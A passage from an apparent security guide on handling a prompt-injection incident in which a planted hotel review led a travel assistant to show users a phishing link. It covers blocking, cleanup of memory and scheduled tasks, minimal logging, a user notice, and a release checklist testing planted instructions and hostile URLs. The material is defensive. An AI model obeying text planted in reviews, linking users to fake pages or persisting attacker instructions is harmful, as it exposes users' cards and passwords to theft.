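Staff block the destination by adding `guest-desk.example` and all its subdomains to the blocked domains. They also report the page to Google Safe Browsing and its hosting company. They should save the full URL as plain text but not paste it into a public scanning service, because OWASP warns against sending sensitive information to such services.

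Blocking the domain helps only briefly, because the attacker can register another within minutes. Staff therefore also switch off the route that the attack used, in this case tappable links in guest reviews. They ask the hotel to delete the review, and they remove it from the company's stored copies of the page. If the assistant saved anything to memory or scheduled a task after reading the review, they delete that too, because otherwise the attack may continue.

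**Finding the affected conversations.** The policy's normal log should already contain enough to identify them, so staff should not need to start recording whole conversations, which would put more private data in another place.

| Record | Leave out |
|---|---|
| Time and app version | The user's question and the answer |
| Route and decision, such as "tap, browser" | The link's label |
| Registrable domain | The rest of the URL, including subdomains |
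| A keyed hash of the source's address | The source's text |
| A random conversation number | The user's name |

A keyed hash is a fingerprint that nobody can reproduce without a secret key. With an ordinary hash, someone who stole the log could hash every likely address and compare the results. A separate, restricted table matches conversation numbers to accounts, and the company deletes both the log and the table after a fixed period, such as 30 days.

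Staff can then search for conversations that used the Seaview page and led to `guest-desk.example`. They can also use the same log to spot an attack before anyone complains, for example when the policy suddenly blocks one domain for many users.

**Notify users.** The app can't see what people typed in the browser, so the company should write to everyone who tapped the link. A person should write the notice, and the app should show it in its own alert area, without a link:

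> **You opened a fake hotel page**
>
> On 12 May you tapped a link to guest-desk.example in an answer from our assistant. The page did not belong to the Seaview hotel.
>
> If you entered a card number, call your bank using the number on the card. If you entered a password, change it wherever you use it.

If a URL leaked data, the notice should list what was leaked, such as the hotel and the dates. In the European Union, a company usually has to report a personal data breach to the regulator within 72 hours of learning about it.

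Finally, the team adds the URL to the hostile list and the review's wording to the planted texts, and reruns both tests before switching the feature back on.

### Release checklist for the travel assistant

| Check | Ready when |
|---|---|
| Hostile URLs and redirects | Android, iOS and the server all give the expected result every time |
| Opened host | The phone contacts the host that the policy approved |
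| Recording | A saved attack with the policy off appears in the log |
| Harmless runs | The attacker's test server receives nothing |
| Planted instructions | 300 separate runs per source cause no request to that server and open no app without a tap |
| Links in answers | Every tappable link shows its domain and its source |
| Payments | The payee and the amount come from the company's records in every run |
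| Model package | The chat template matches the original maker's |
| Clients | Every program that shows answers has passed the replay |
| Old versions | The server sends plain text to any version without the current checks |
| Off switches | Staff have tried each one on the newest and oldest versions |
| Log | It contains no full URLs and no conversation text |
| Incident | A named person can use the switches at any hour, and a draft notice is ready |
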